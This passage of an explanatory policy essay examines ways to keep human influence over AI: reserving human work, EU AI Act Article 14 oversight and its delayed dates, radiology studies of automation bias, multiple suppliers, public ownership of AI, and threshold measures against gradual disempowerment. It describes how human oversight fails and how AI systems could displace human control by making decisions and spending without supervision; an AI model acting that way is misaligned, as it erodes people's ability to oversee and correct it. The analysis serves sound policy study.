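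Both methods can fail even if everyone obeys the rules. A controller might keep the job but approve whatever the AI proposes. The law would have to reserve the work as well as the job, for example by requiring people to run part of the grid without AI for one day a month. That costs money, and the cost grows as AI gets better than people at the work. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue and using some of it to subsidise human work in key sectors. Falk and Tsoukalas's automation tax could raise money for the same purpose.

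### Required human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a system identifies people from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

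These duties do not apply yet. The first were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a new law has delayed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the new law, the stated reason for the first delay is that the technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance weren't ready.

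Oversight also fails if the overseer can't spot a mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the size of the effect may differ in a real hospital.

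*From model failure to system harm* cites a larger study that found a smaller effect. In this randomised study of 457 clinicians, systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Images that explained the AI's output did not significantly protect clinicians from following bad advice.

Making overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on developers, because over-reliance also depends on where people use a system. For example, a developer can install a stop button, but the hospital decides whether a radiologist has one minute or ten to check each scan.

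Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to keep staff who could take over the work after someone presses the stop button. If overseers can't properly check an AI's work, their approval may make a faulty system look safer than it is.

### Several suppliers and human fallback

Genus and Stirling describe one of Collingridge's own answers to the dilemma, which was to keep several technical options available so that society never relies on a single technology. They add that many small units leave more options than a few large, specialised ones. A health service could do this by using two approved suppliers to read its scans and keeping enough radiologists for the urgent cases. Emil Michael drew a similar lesson about suppliers from the Pentagon's reliance on Claude.

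A second supplier adds much more protection if its failures don't share a cause with the first's. Suppose each supplier is unavailable on one day in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both are down on only one day in 10,000. If half of each supplier's failures come from a data centre they share, both are down on about one day in 200.

A flaw that several AI systems share is harder to notice than a breakdown that hits them all. Two systems trained on similar data may miss the same tumours, so each would seem to confirm the other's result. Gans argues that market pressure and scientists' incentives lead to too few basic designs for AI. By the time harm appears, the dominant design may be so far ahead that a safer one can't replace it. Gans therefore suggests public funding for designs that companies aren't developing.

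Keeping staff who can take over from AI protects against faults that all AI systems share, though people make mistakes of their own. But these staff are easy to cut. If a hospital has not needed its spare radiologists for ten years, a new manager may see them as waste, and without regular drills nobody could show otherwise. A law could require hospitals to keep the staff and hold the drills, but a government short of money might relax it after enough years without an emergency.

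### Wide ownership of AI

If people owned the machines, they would have an income without wages and perhaps some say over what the machines did. Kulveit and colleagues suggest redistributing part of the revenue from AI and restricting the assets that AI systems may own. Davidson's proposal to give everyone a one-time grant of capital would go further.

How much power people gained would depend on who voted the shares and whether citizens could sell them. Suppose a public fund owned 30% of a country's AI companies on behalf of its citizens. If the fund's managers cast the votes, citizens would receive dividends but the managers would have the influence. If citizens could sell their shares, many who needed money would sell, and a few buyers might own most of the shares within a generation. If they couldn't sell, they would depend on whoever ran the fund. As jesswhittles says of basic income,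 making sure that people without jobs have money is very different from making sure that they have power.

Wide ownership could also make voters reluctant to cut back on AI, as pension savings might. And it would be hard to achieve in a country with no large AI companies. Its government would have to buy shares abroad, at prices that might already reflect expected profits, and a foreign government could later restrict or seize the shares.

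### Measures that trigger action

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly. In the economy, they would track AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would track how much widely consumed content people create. In politics, they would track how much AI takes part in lobbying and how complex new laws are, as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

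A measure changes nothing unless someone has to act on it, so a parliament could decide in advance what must happen when a figure crosses a set threshold. For example, a benefits office might have to stop automating further work whenever its staff caught fewer than three in four of the errors planted to test them.

The threshold for acting has to leave enough time for the remedy to take effect. Suppose a country needs at least 400 specialists, loses 5% of its specialists a year and takes six years to train new ones. It has to begin training while it still has about 540.

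For most measures of human influence, nobody knows what level should trigger action. Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question, along with how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Companies could also improve their results on a measure without giving people more influence, for instance by having a manager sign every decision that AI makes.

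Legislators can also change a limit they have set, as the EU did when it moved the date for its oversight rules, and they may have a good reason.

### The missing plan

Kulveit and colleagues also propose ways to strengthen people's influence. These include faster and more representative democratic processes, AI output that people can understand in fields such as law, and better forecasting tools, so that people can see where a policy is leading and change it.

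They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Each limit means forgoing something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more firms and governments stand to gain by evading the limit. The limits would also need wide international support.

For the longer term, Kulveit and colleagues call for research into keeping a whole society of people and AI systems in line with human interests. But they have no compelling picture of success, and they acknowledge that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. A stopgap that kept reversal practical for twenty years would still be useful, provided someone spent those years working out what should replace it.
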